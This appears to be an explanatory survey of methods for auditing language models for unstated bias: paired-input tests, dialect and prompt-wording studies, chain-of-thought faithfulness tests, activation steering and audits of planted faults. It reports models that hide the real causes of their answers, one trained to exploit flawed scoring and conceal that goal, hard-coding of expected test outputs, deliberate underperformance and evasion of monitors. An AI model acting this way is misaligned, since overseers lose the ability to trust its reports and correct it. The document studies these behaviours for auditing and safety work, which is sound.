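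*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) applies the name-based design to medicine. It uses two names for each group, because a single name may also suggest an age or a social class. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of gender bias in emergency triage, includes a similar control, replacing a name with another typical of the same sex and race, such as Keisha with Aaliyah. If this swap also changes decisions, race and sex can't be the reason for those changes.

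### Why only the flips count

Suppose a lender tests a model on 2,500 loan applications, each in two versions, A and B. The numbers are invented, but they resemble those in the experiment on applicants' religion described in the first section.

| | B approved | B rejected |
|---|---|---|
| A approved | 1,300 | 222 |
| A rejected | 130 | 848 |

The model approves 1,522 applications in version A and 1,430 in version B, a difference of 92, or 3.7 percentage points. The whole difference comes from the 352 flips, because the 2,148 pairs with matching decisions add equally to both totals.

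If the changed detail has no effect, each flip is equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. In 352 tosses we would expect 176 heads, with a standard deviation of √352/2, or 9.4. The observed 222 is 4.9 standard deviations above that. McNemar's test expresses the same comparison as a square:

(222 − 130)² / (222 + 130) = 92² / 352 ≈ 24.

Chance alone gives a value above 3.84 in 5% of tests, and above 24 about once in a million.

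Pairing makes the test much more sensitive because each applicant serves as their own comparison. If the lender had sent version A to 2,500 applicants and version B to 2,500 others, differences between strong and weak applicants would have added to the uncertainty. With the same approval rates, the corresponding statistic would be only about 7.

Instability makes a bias harder to detect. If there were 1,200 flips instead of 352, with the same surplus of 92, the statistic would also fall to about 7. That would still count as significant in an ordinary test, but not in a stricter one that allows for a search through many details.

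### Searching for biases that nobody has listed

People usually choose which detail to change, so the test covers only what they already suspect. Arcuschin and colleagues built a program that proposes which details to change.

The program first sorts the applications into ten clusters by content and takes three from each. OpenAI's model o3 reads these 30 applications and suggests attributes that might sway a biased person. For each attribute, it also writes one instruction for adding it to the text and another for removing it. o3 isn't given the tested model's answers, so chance patterns in those answers can't influence its suggestions. It proposed between 131 and 260 attributes for each of the study's three tasks.

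A second model writes the paired versions of each application, and a third checks whether they differ in anything besides the intended attribute. This check removed 42% of the attributes left after the program deleted duplicates.

The program then checks whether the attribute appears as a reason in the tested model's chain of thought, because the aim is to find unverbalized biases. Merely repeating a fact from the application doesn't count. The program drops an attribute if it appears as a reason in more than 30% of the model's answers to the original applications. It checks again after running the paired versions, but only on flips, since those are the evidence of bias.

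The program runs the paired tests in stages, starting with about 200 pairs per attribute and enlarging the sample at each stage. It abandons an attribute if the chance of reaching a significant result falls below 1%. It accepts one early only if the evidence is very strong, because repeatedly checking the results and stopping at the first significant one produces too many false alarms. The program also divides the usual 5% significance threshold by the number of attributes it tests. With 100 attributes, McNemar's statistic must exceed about 12 instead of 3.84.

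On the hiring task, this process reduced 90 attributes to six for GPT-4.1. The program dropped 14 because the model cited them in its ordinary answers and 45 because it cited them when decisions flipped. Another 25 had no significant effect. Of the remaining six, three were different ways of signalling gender and three were different ways of signalling race, so the six results amount to two biases.

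### What the search found

Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven models from 2025: Claude Sonnet 4, QwQ-32B, GPT-4.1, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two sizes of Gemma 3. The table shows how many of them had each kind of unverbalized bias.

| Task | Applications | Towards women | Towards ethnic minorities | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 1,336 | 5 | 5 | Spanish ability (1) |
| Loans | 2,500 | 5 | 2 | Good English (3), formal tone (2), minority religion (1) |
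| University admission | 1,500 | 3 | 4 | None |

In hiring, the shifts were between 2.7 and 5.1 percentage points. All the gender biases in the study favoured women, and all the racial biases favoured minority applicants. Karvonen and Marks (covered in the next section) had already found biases in the same direction in the hiring data when they tested attributes they had chosen themselves.

In one loan application, a janitor reported an income of $156,564. When the text described him as Caucasian, Claude Sonnet 4 called the income inconsistent with his job, raised the possibility of fraud and rejected the application. When it described him as African American, the model called the income strong and approved the loan. Neither answer gave ethnicity as a reason, and a reviewer who saw only one of them might have found it sensible.

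The preferences for Spanish, good English and formal writing were new findings. To test whether the Spanish result reflected a general preference for people who speak more languages, the researchers tried French, German and Mandarin on four models, with 200 pairs each. Spanish raised acceptance by 3.5 to 5.0 points. French and German had effects between −2.5 and 2.0 points, and Mandarin had a large effect in only one model. This suggests that the models respond partly to ethnicity or culture, but none of these results passed the study's strict test.

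The program excludes any bias that the model mentions in its answers, even a large one. In the hiring task, good English raised acceptance by 21.5 points, but the program excluded this bias because the model cited English proficiency in 79% of its answers. The table therefore shows the small shifts that the models didn't mention and omits larger ones that they did.

### What the search can miss

To measure how often the program finds a bias, Arcuschin and colleagues instructed Gemma 3 27B to approve or reject loans according to a particular attribute and to conceal that it was doing so. The program found 34 of the 40 hidden biases (85%) and correctly identified the direction of each. It missed the other six because it misclassified them as cited by the model. It also correctly excluded all 40 biases that the researchers had told the model to state openly.

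The 85% probably overstates how well the program finds natural biases. The planted instructions told the model *always* to approve or reject, so their effects should be far stronger than a shift of 3 points. The researchers calculate that with 1,600 pairs, a limit of 0.1% and a fifth of the pairs flipping, a bias must reach about 4.6 points to have an 80% chance of detection. The planted biases also came from the program's own list of attributes, so the experiment can't measure how often o3 fails to suggest the right one.

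Some of the shifts that Arcuschin and colleagues report may be too high, because a bias whose true effect is near their strict limits passes mainly when chance makes the effect look larger. They call the measured shifts lower bounds because the limits exclude borderline findings, but this reduces the number of biases found without making the measured shifts smaller.

Some shifts may also come from the editing itself. For nine attributes, the researchers had the paired résumés rewritten three times and tested them on Gemma 3 12B. All nine, including a more professional email address and a willingness to relocate, raised acceptance in every rewrite, by 0.2 to 3.1 points. Those may be legitimate advantages, but it is also possible that almost any addition to a résumé helps. The French and German tests help check this, because they added comparable text and usually had little effect.

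### Dialect

A person's way of writing can reveal their background even if they never state it. Sociolinguists use matched guises to test how people react to dialects. Listeners rate recordings in two dialects without knowing that the same person made both. Hofmann and colleagues (2024) adapted the method to language models by giving them texts in African American English and Standard American English.

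According to *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), which summarizes that work, the models expressed relatively positive stereotypes about African Americans when a prompt mentioned race, but negative judgments when only the dialect implied it. The gap was especially large in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback. Researchers who use a test that names the group can therefore wrongly conclude that training has removed a bias that subtler cues still trigger.

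In *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, Abdullah and Orji (2026) extended the design to judgments about housing. They compared the two American varieties with Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin, and reported separate biases related to race and to a dialect's prestige. Comparing the two Nigerian varieties helps to distinguish these biases, because both varieties signal a Black African speaker but only one is a standard language.

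Reward models, which score answers during training, may be one source of the problem. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) found that they often rate African American English lower. *Dialect vs Demographics* puts the average loss of accuracy at 4%. It also cites estimates that the dialect makes up at most 0.18% of the documents in major training sets.

Dialect tests are less precise than name swaps because rewriting a text in another dialect changes many words at once. A model might give a lower rating because of informality or unfamiliar spelling as well as race. A negative stereotype also doesn't always lead to a harmful decision. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) measures which stereotypes models associate with a text and leaves their effect on complete decision systems to later research.

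### Typing errors and tone in patients' messages

In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) studied changes to a patient's writing that shouldn't affect treatment. They asked four models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3, for advice on 61 cancer cases and 147 health questions from Reddit. Another model recorded whether each answer told the patient to manage the problem at home, see a clinician, or get a test or other resource.

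The models generate text partly at random, so their advice can change even when the message doesn't. Gourabathina and colleagues also reran the original messages and subtracted the changes that appeared in those reruns. The table shows the additional changes, in percentage points, for the question about managing at home.

| Edit to the message | Extra changes in advice | Extra changes towards less care |
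|---|---|---|
| Colourful language | 12.9 | 6.5 |
| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 3.0 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.2 |
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 1.0 (not significant) |
| Extra white space | 6.4 | 3.6 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 5.2 |

Typing errors made this advice less stable without clearly reducing care. Colourful language had a larger effect on both measures, but such edits can also change how serious a symptom sounds. A model made the tone edits, which the researchers name as a limitation.

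The last column doesn't prove a bias towards less care. A model that becomes less stable will change its advice more often in both directions, so we would also need to know how many patients got advice to seek more care. Gourabathina and colleagues interpret the results as general brittleness and don't claim that a given edit will reliably move advice in one direction.

Most edits were more likely to change the advice on whether to see a clinician for women than for men, and women were more likely to lose a recommendation they needed. Gender gaps also appeared when the researchers removed explicit references to gender and grouped patients by the gender the model guessed. In a separate experiment with simulated conversations, seven kinds of edit lowered diagnostic accuracy by 5 to 9 points.

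Gourabathina told MIT News that developers often test such models on exam questions, although hospitals may use them for different tasks, such as judging how serious a case is. Exam questions don't contain the typing errors and emotional language of real messages. The tested models are now old, so the effects may be larger or smaller in current ones.

### Why the direction differs

Arcuschin and colleagues found preferences for women and minority applicants, but the studies of dialect and patient messages found effects that harmed similar groups. One possible reason is that developers train models to avoid well-known forms of discrimination. Arcuschin and colleagues suggest that this training may overcorrect, but they have no direct evidence. Testing the idea would require comparing a model before and after such training, with everything else unchanged.

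Overcorrection could also be consistent with the dialect results if the training covered explicit statements about race and familiar names but not ways of writing, though this is a guess. Names also imply identity rather than state it, so whether identity is stated or implied can't alone explain why name swaps favoured minorities while dialect led to negative judgments.

The results also depend on the task. The hiring experiment used only a software engineering job, and a model that favours women for that job might favour men for nursing. In medicine, a favourable result is harder to define, because more treatment isn't always better.

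A model can show a bias in one setting or language but not in another. When Arcuschin and colleagues tested Gemma 2 9B on a decision task, they found none of the demographic biases that an earlier study had reported in debates and career advice. In GPT-3.5-turbo, they found six significant biases in English, one in Arabic and none in Russian.

The way a tester presents a pair of inputs can affect the result. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* reports stronger bias when a model judges texts in two dialects together. *Same Facts, Different Updates* studies a similar choice in medical allocation, where a model sees a second version of a case with or without its earlier answer. A lender that assesses applicants one at a time should therefore test its model on one application at a time.

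### Rewording the question

Paired inputs can also differ only in how the prompt asks for an answer. Sclar and colleagues (2023) varied formatting, such as spacing and separators, and reported large changes in test scores. Salinas and Morstatter (2024) found that changes as small as an added space could alter answers, and they applied the phrase "butterfly effect" to prompts.

Later studies tested more wordings. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reviews one in which Llama-2-70B-chat scored 9.4% with its worst prompt and 54.9% with its best. Another study, of 20 models and 39 tasks, found that paraphrasing the prompt changed which model scored highest.

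*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues that much of this effect comes from how researchers score the answers. A common method for multiple-choice questions compares the probabilities that the model assigns to each option, such as "A" or "B", and counts the highest as the answer, without reading what the model writes. If a prompt leads the model to begin with a sentence instead of a letter, these probabilities may poorly predict the answer it would have written. Other scoring programs search the text for an exact phrase and reject correct answers that are worded differently.

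Hua and colleagues gave seven models the same questions in 12 wordings. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% under the usual scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another language model judged whether each written answer was correct, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points. The ranking of four open models also became much more consistent. On mathematics problems, where the ordinary scoring program could recognize equivalent expressions, the two methods gave similarly stable results.

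This shows that some early studies measured the scoring method as well as the model. But the wording still affected whether some answers were right. In a sample of answers checked by people, only 73% of the questions had the same result, right or wrong, under all 12 wordings. The share was 86% for ARC-Challenge and 52% for GPQA-Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions.

Both findings can be true because gains and losses cancel in an average. In *Beyond Surface Forms* (2026), a large Gemma model's accuracy on logic problems hardly changed after small edits, although some answers went from right to wrong and others from wrong to right. A stable average may be enough for someone choosing a model, but the individual answer matters to a patient or loan applicant.

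*What Did I Do Wrong?* (Errica, Siracusano and colleagues, 2024) proposes measuring these changes directly with a sensitivity score, which is how much a model's predictions vary across rephrasings. The score can be calculated without knowing the correct answers. It also avoids part of the scoring dispute when a model must end with a clear decision. In the loan experiment by Arcuschin and colleagues, for example, a scoring program couldn't easily record an approval as a rejection.

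Newer results vary widely between models and tasks:

- *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) found that changing the format of numbers flipped 63.1% of the answers from Mistral-7B, a small and fairly old model. The software always chose the most probable token, so random token choice can't explain this.
- *PSF-Med* (2026) reports an elevenfold difference in flip rates between models that answer questions about medical images. Rewordings that switched between asking about the presence and the absence of a finding caused the most flips, and simple synonyms caused the fewest.
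- *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) paraphrased 262 questions about what to protect first, such as a dog or a painting left in the rain. It found no statistically reliable shift in any of four models.

*Brittlebench* found that frontier models lost about as much accuracy as open ones, so prompt sensitivity hasn't disappeared as models have improved. But the protection study shows that it isn't universal.

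An automated judge can itself be sensitive to its prompt, so *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) varies the tested model's prompt and the judge's prompt separately. Hua and colleagues compared two judges on ARC-Challenge and got nearly the same results, so their findings are unlikely to be due to one unusual judge.

### The flip rate of unchanged inputs

A model may change some of its decisions when it receives the same case twice. *Instability Floors* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) calls the rate of these changes the instability floor. Testers need this figure to interpret the effect of changing one detail. If changing a patient's sex alters a model's decision in 9% of cases, but repeating the same case also alters it in 9%, the patient's sex may not be the cause.

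Researchers ran a medical model ten times on each of 16 invented cases, leaving the input unchanged. Its actions differed in 8.7% of the comparisons between runs. The rate was 2.2% for sending a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for advising caution with controlled drugs, a decision for which the model had no written criteria. Across six models, the average rate with unchanged input ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%, so a tester can't assume that a rate measured for one model or decision applies to another.

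Random token choice and rounding can both make a model give different answers to the same input, as the previous section explained. With random choice turned off, three of four models running on the researchers' own machines stopped doing this, but a commercially hosted one didn't. *EQUITRIAGE* measured its floor by running 500 cases twice, but on a different service from the one it used for most of its experiment, so its figure is only an approximation.

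Subtracting the floor doesn't give the size of a bias. Suppose a model approves an applicant with probability p in version A and q in version B. Then

flip rate = p(1 − q) + q(1 − p).

Two runs of version A disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), and two runs of version B disagree with probability 2q(1 − q). Bellibatlu and colleagues show that the flip rate equals the average of these two probabilities plus (q − p)². A small bias, q − p, adds almost nothing to the flip rate because it is squared.

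If p = 0.5 and q = 0.6, the floors are 50% and 48%, and the flip rate is 49% + 1% = 50%. A bias of 10 percentage points puts the flip rate only one point above the average floor. A tester who measured the floor on version A alone would see no increase.

The invented loan test would have the same problem. If version A raised every applicant's chance of approval by 3.7 points, the bias would add only about three flips to 2,500 pairs. McNemar's test would still detect the bias, because it compares the number of flips in each direction. It needs only one run of each version, since random flips are equally likely to go either way. So the floor is needed to interpret a flip rate, but a flip rate no higher than the floor isn't evidence of fairness.

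Harmless edits can also change a model's answers, and rerunning the same input doesn't measure this. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares the change being tested with a paraphrase that alters a similar share of the text. Swapping the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions changed 14.9% of DeepSeek-R1's answers, while paraphrasing one sentence changed 14.1%, or about seven fewer answers. The gender swap is therefore little evidence that the model is especially sensitive to gender.

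*ReJump* (2025) divides the variation across prompt wordings by the variation across random seeds. A ratio near 1 means that rewording the prompt produces about as much variation as changing the seed.

Yang and colleagues also reanalysed MedPerturb, a data set from an earlier study that had reported effects of patients' gender and writing style. When they compared these effects with those of paraphrasing, only 5 of 120 tests were significant. Chance alone would produce about six at the usual 5% threshold. This weakens the case that models are specifically sensitive to those attributes, but the instability can still be harmful because patients get different advice for no good reason.

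Some biases remain after this comparison. Yang and colleagues had models infer people's occupations from short biographies, and changing the person's gender shifted the answers in a consistent direction. The effect was small, but a method that measured the direction of the shifts detected it clearly.

Proving that a bias affected a particular person is much harder. If an applicant has about a 50% chance of approval, detecting a 10-point difference between two versions of the application takes about 390 runs of each version. A test on thousands of applicants can therefore show that a model is biased without identifying who lost a loan because of it.

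## Checks of a model's stated reasons and internal workings

A paired-input test can show that an applicant's name shifts a model's decisions, but not how. To investigate the mechanism, auditors can read the chain of thought, which is the text a language model writes before its answer, or examine the numbers inside the network as it works.

### Planting a hint in the question

Researchers usually don't know what caused a model's answer, so they can't check its chain of thought against the real cause. Instead, they add a possible cause themselves. They ask a multiple-choice question, ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong option, and keep the cases where the model changes its answer to that option. The hint probably caused most of these changes, so a complete chain of thought should mention it.

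Turpin and colleagues published a well-known early version in 2023. They arranged the answer options in a prompt so that the right one was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that position even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that the models' explanations never mentioned the pattern and argued for the wrong answers in detail. According to *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026), Turpin's team also found that explanations often justified answers based on a social stereotype without naming the stereotype.

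In 2025, Anthropic tested whether two models trained to reason at length would mention a hint that had changed their answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek-R1 in about 39%. The chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a long explanation can still be incomplete.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models with 498 questions. Text hints changed 10,276 answers, and the models disclosed the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The disclosure rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The table shows the results for each type of hint, using two measures.

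| What the hint claimed | Answers changed | Disclosed, by model judge | Disclosed, by phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option before | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor favours it | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata lists it as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The grading system expects it | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone found it through unauthorized access | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

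One method used a model judge to assess whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The other searched for telltale phrases and sent only unclear cases to a panel of three models. A chain of thought can mention the professor and then justify the answer on other grounds, which may explain why the two methods' results differ so much for that hint.

The wording of the hint probably matters too. DeepSeek-R1 disclosed hints in 74.8% of cases in Young's test, almost twice the rate that Anthropic reported. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a looser criterion for disclosure and possible updates to the model. These percentages therefore depend on the test and can't serve as a general score for a model's honesty.

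Hint tests may also overstate how often explanations omit the real cause, according to a warning cited by Barez and colleagues. One possible reason is that a model's answer can change by chance. When it does, the model has roughly a one-in-three chance of landing on the hinted option, even though the hint had no influence for the explanation to disclose.

Users who see only the final answer learn much less. In a rougher keyword count, Young found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%.

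### Cues that arrive indirectly

A hidden bias is more likely to start with a detail the model has to interpret, such as a name or a hobby in a document, than with a conspicuous cue like a Stanford professor's opinion. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested cues closer to this kind of detail on 15 open-weight models, including 2026 models such as DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6.

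The questions had no settled answer; one was about a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The models also received information about someone's preferences, such as their politics, either in the user's message or from a software tool. Some of this information stated the preferences directly, and some, such as emails and browsing history, only implied them. The researchers counted a disclosure only if the chain of thought included an explicit decision to tailor the answer.

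All 15 models disclosed their tailoring less often when the cue came from a tool than when it came from the user's message, and less often when they had to infer the preference. Undisclosed tailoring was 3 to 21 percentage points more common with tool cues. Instructing the models to name the source of all relevant information narrowed this gap in seven models and widened it in four. In four of the seven models where the gap narrowed, the main reason was that they disclosed cues in the user's message less often.

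Gema and colleagues also had GPT-5.6-Luna look for signs of tailoring in eight models, each the largest in its family. Its AUC was between 0.71 and 0.73, where 0.5 is chance. Reading the chain of thought raised the AUC by less than 0.02 over reading only the conversation and the answer.

Some of the answers may have matched the preference by coincidence, since each question had two sides and only 43% to 58% of the answers followed the cue, depending on how it was delivered. A coincidental match involves no influence to disclose or detect, so the test may overstate how much the models concealed.

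According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol's, and auditors need methods that go beyond reading it. OpenAI based this largely on tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, so the finding doesn't measure how often Astra leaves an ordinary bias out of its reasoning. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts were alarmed by Astra's looped design, which passes data through the same layers repeatedly. They worried less about Astra itself than about setting a precedent for models whose reasoning nobody can read.

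Many researchers still rely on chains of thought as explanations. Barez and colleagues estimate that 217 of 1,000 papers from 2024 and 2025 base central claims on the accuracy of these explanations, including 14 of 35 medical papers. The counts are approximate because GPT-4o classified the papers.

### When a task needs written reasoning

One reply to these results is that most of the test questions were too easy. Emmons and colleagues argued in 2025 that a model that can answer without writing out its reasoning may choose the answer first and make up the explanation afterwards. On a harder task, the model has to write down intermediate results, because it does only a limited amount of computation for each token. A reader should then be able to find the important steps in the text.

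Some experiments support this. In 2025, Emmons and colleagues found that monitoring was almost perfect on tasks that required reasoning, and Baker and colleagues reported that monitors reliably caught models cheating on programming tasks.

In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) tested the argument on harder problems. In one, a model chose among several diagnoses from a patient's details and laboratory results. The researchers counted the reasoning as necessary only if the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the right diagnosis without it.

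They then compared how often the model was right with an attribute such as the patient's sex in the record (p₁) and without it (p₀). The share of correct diagnoses that the attribute influenced is at least

R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁.

If the model is right 50% of the time with the attribute and 40% without it, R is 0.2. The attribute then influenced at least a fifth of the correct diagnoses and should appear in the chains of thought at least that often.

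In the experiment, sex influenced at least 19% of the correct diagnoses that needed reasoning, and a clinical attribute influenced at least 24%, but the chains of thought almost never mentioned either. Some diseases are more common in one sex, so using a patient's sex can be medically appropriate, and this descriptive bias isn't necessarily unfair. But a doctor reading the explanation can't judge a factor it leaves out.

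Bürger and colleagues' explanation is that a task may need written reasoning even if the bias doesn't. For example, a model might need many written steps to convert laboratory values into familiar units, but take the patient's age into account in a single step. They also report failures where the attribute affected the necessary steps themselves. They expect monitoring to be reliable only when a model has to spend many consecutive steps on the factor in question, as probably happened in the experiments by Emmons and colleagues.

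Chains of thought may be better suited to revealing plans than biases, because cheating on a programming task can take a lot of planning, while reacting to a name on a résumé takes very little computation.

### Activations, probes and directions

Researchers look at the activations of a network's neurons to find influences that the model never mentions in its text. A large language model produces thousands of activations for each token at every layer. A single activation often has no clear meaning, but certain combinations, called directions, rise or fall with a recognizable property of the text. Researchers can find a direction by averaging the activations separately for two groups of inputs, such as résumés with women's names and those with men's names, and subtracting one average from the other.

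A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property from a network's activations. If a probe can predict an applicant's gender, those activations contain information about gender. The network may not use that information in its decision, though, and might use it only to choose the right pronoun. To find out whether it affects the decision, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the decision changes.

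Internal analysis can also contradict a model's plausible explanation. Barez and colleagues describe a study in which Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. Its activations showed that it combined ordinary calculation with something like a lookup table for sums of numbers close to these. When the researchers asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of adding digits and carrying the one. The answer was right and the explanation made sense, so a reader had no reason to doubt it.

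### Hiring bias in realistic prompts

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) applied these methods to models that decide which job applicants to interview. Earlier studies had found that telling a model to ignore race and gender removed its bias, and Karvonen and Marks confirmed this with simple prompts. They then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page.

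With the simple prompts, the gap between interview rates for Black and white applicants was at most about 2 percentage points in all four open-weight models. When the prompts included details about Meta, Mistral Small 24B's gap rose from 2 points to 11, in favour of Black applicants. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered yes or no directly. Gender gaps, which favoured women, were generally smaller. The prompts still included an instruction not to discriminate. Removing the phrases about diversity from Meta's description made little difference.

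Written reasoning had an unpredictable effect. When the commercial models reasoned before answering, the gap disappeared, but it returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. *Does Thinking Help Fairness?* (2026) similarly reports that reasoning removed some differences between paired inputs but created others about five times as large per pair.

Karvonen and Marks found no mention of race or gender in any of the explanations they checked. These included Claude 4 Sonnet's reasoning on 63 résumés where its decision changed when the applicant's race or gender changed. With no mentions in 63 cases, the true rate of mentions is unlikely to be above 5%. Some of those changes may have been due to chance, but not all, because the model selected Black and female applicants for interviews 10 to 11 percentage points more often.

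### Removing the bias from inside

Karvonen and Marks then calculated directions for race and gender from a separate set of invented scenarios. Whenever an open-weight model processed a résumé, they shifted its activations to the midpoint between the two groups along each direction:

v′ = v − (v · u − b)u.

Here v is the list of activations, u is the direction, scaled to length 1, and b is the midpoint. Suppose there are only two activations, which average (6, 3) for women's names and (2, 3) for men's names. The averages differ only in the first number, so u points along that number, and b is 4, halfway between 6 and 2. A résumé with activations (5, 7) becomes (4, 7), which removes the difference along the gender direction and leaves the second number unchanged.

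This edit reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every test, and usually to below 1 point. Changing the activations changed the decisions, which is much stronger evidence that the models used this information than a probe can provide.

The edit lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, by 0.10 points for Mistral Small 24B, 0.48 for Gemma-2 27B, 1.11 for Gemma-3 27B and 3.71 for Gemma-3 12B. A simpler edit that set the directions to zero made the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. In settings where the models had shown no bias, the full edit changed the average acceptance rate by at most 1.8 points.

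The study covered only two racial groups, two genders and résumés from information technology, and most of its prompts lacked a detailed job description. The method also needs labelled examples of the attribute, so it can't remove a bias that nobody has thought of.

The direction of these biases again raises the question of whether training against discrimination overcorrects. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (2026) compares models before and after the training that teaches them to follow human instructions and preferences. Models trained only on ordinary text showed small demographic effects, while those with the further training showed much larger ones. The latter favoured women and Black applicants, as overcorrection would predict, but they also penalized disabled applicants, which overcorrection alone doesn't explain.

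### Searching for planted faults

Karvonen and Marks knew which attributes to look for. To measure how well auditors can find an unknown fault, researchers plant one in a model and ask others to identify it. Marks and colleagues did this in 2025 with a language model trained to exploit flaws in the scoring of its answers and to conceal that objective. Four teams with different levels of access investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three found it. One failure among four teams is too little evidence to separate the effect of access from differences in skill.

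Another audit in 2025 more clearly suggests that auditors' level of access affects what they can detect. Taylor and colleagues tested whether auditors could identify models that deliberately underperformed, and access to the models' inputs and outputs alone wasn't enough.

Human audits are hard to repeat because the auditors can't forget the answer. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, therefore used an AI agent as the investigator. They built 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. One version favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. The *AuditBench* team trained some versions on example conversations and others on documents describing the behaviour, then trained every version not to confess to it.

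The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned the model, sometimes with an extra tool, and then made ten guesses about the planted behaviour. An audit succeeded if any guess was right. The table shows some of the success rates across all 56 models.

| Investigator's tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus having the model continue raw text | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus having the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
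| Chat, plus fixing the first words of the model's reply | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus shifting the activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

In the three most successful tools, a helper model wrote many varied prompts. Without the helper, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat. The investigator often failed to use the tools well. In two-thirds of the runs where it was able to make the model under investigation continue raw text, it never did so.

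Success also depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. The average success rate across tools was 51.3% for the easiest group, which had learned the behaviour from documents and received the weaker training against confessing. It was 22.2% for the hardest group, which had learned the behaviour from conversations and received the stronger training. No tool raised success in the hardest group by more than 2.1 points over ordinary chat.

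Tools that read or changed activations helped mainly with the easiest group, where they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They lowered the success rate by almost 4 percentage points among models with the stronger training against confessing. Shifting activations towards honesty was especially misleading, because models then often admitted to faults they didn't have and the investigator followed these false leads.

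In other cases, the investigator had useful internal evidence but misread it. One model tended to write code that only reproduced the expected test results. Analysis of its activations revealed features related to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the investigator asked only general questions about puzzles and coding. These results don't show that internal evidence is worthless, because a more capable investigator might get more from the same tools.

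### What an outsider cannot check

Auditors can run different checks depending on what a developer gives them.

| Access | What an auditor can do |
|---|---|
| Inputs and answers | Run paired-input tests and measure instability |
| Full chains of thought | Check whether the stated reasons include a factor that changed the decision |
| Control over the exact text the model receives | Fix the start of a reply, or have the model continue raw text |
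| Weights and activations | Train probes, and remove a direction to see whether decisions change |
| Training data and the means to retrain | Test which data caused a bias |

A customer of a commercial service may have only the first kind of access. In *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), GPT-5 declined to share its reasoning on 99 of 100 prompts meant to elicit it, while the other models never declined. The researchers based their category for these refusals on GPT-5's own replies, which may have inflated the difference between the models.

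Inputs and outputs can be enough to discover a bias, as the search by Arcuschin and colleagues showed, but they are much less useful for finding out what the model is responding to. Karvonen and Marks removed names from résumés and added membership of a college's alumni network. The models favoured applicants from two historically Black colleges, Howard and Morehouse, over those from two mostly white ones, Georgetown and Emory. Someone who saw only the inputs and outputs couldn't tell whether the models were responding to race, prestige or something else about the colleges.

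Karvonen and Marks had access to the activations, so they could apply the race direction they had calculated from the invented scenarios. The preference largely disappeared, which suggests that the college was acting as a proxy for race. The direction may also reflect other things associated with race in the training text, so this result isn't proof.

An outsider also can't rule out a shortcut that produces the right answer with a sensible explanation. Barez and colleagues list this as a failure that only access to the model's internals can detect. Outsiders can't easily confirm that a developer has removed a bias either, because nobody can test every prompt and a fair result on one set of prompts may not hold on another, as the company details showed.

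### From planted faults to natural ones

Even with better access, auditors could not be sure how well their audits find faults that arise naturally. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small, recognizable part of its internal representation. A bias that develops gradually from many sources may be more spread out and harder to find.

Natural biases can also be too small to notice in conversation, whereas several of the planted behaviours, such as flattery, show up in ordinary replies. A hiring bias of 4 percentage points changes only a few decisions in every hundred, and each may look reasonable. An investigator could read dozens of conversations without seeing anything wrong, and would need hundreds of paired inputs to detect the pattern.

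Planted faults may be harder to find than natural ones in one respect, because researchers train the models not to disclose them. Before that training, the models often described their hidden behaviour when asked. Nobody trains a hiring model to conceal a preference for certain names, but asking it may not help either. Some of the models with planted faults had learned from 40,000 documents describing their behaviour, whereas a model with a natural bias may have no description of it in its training data.

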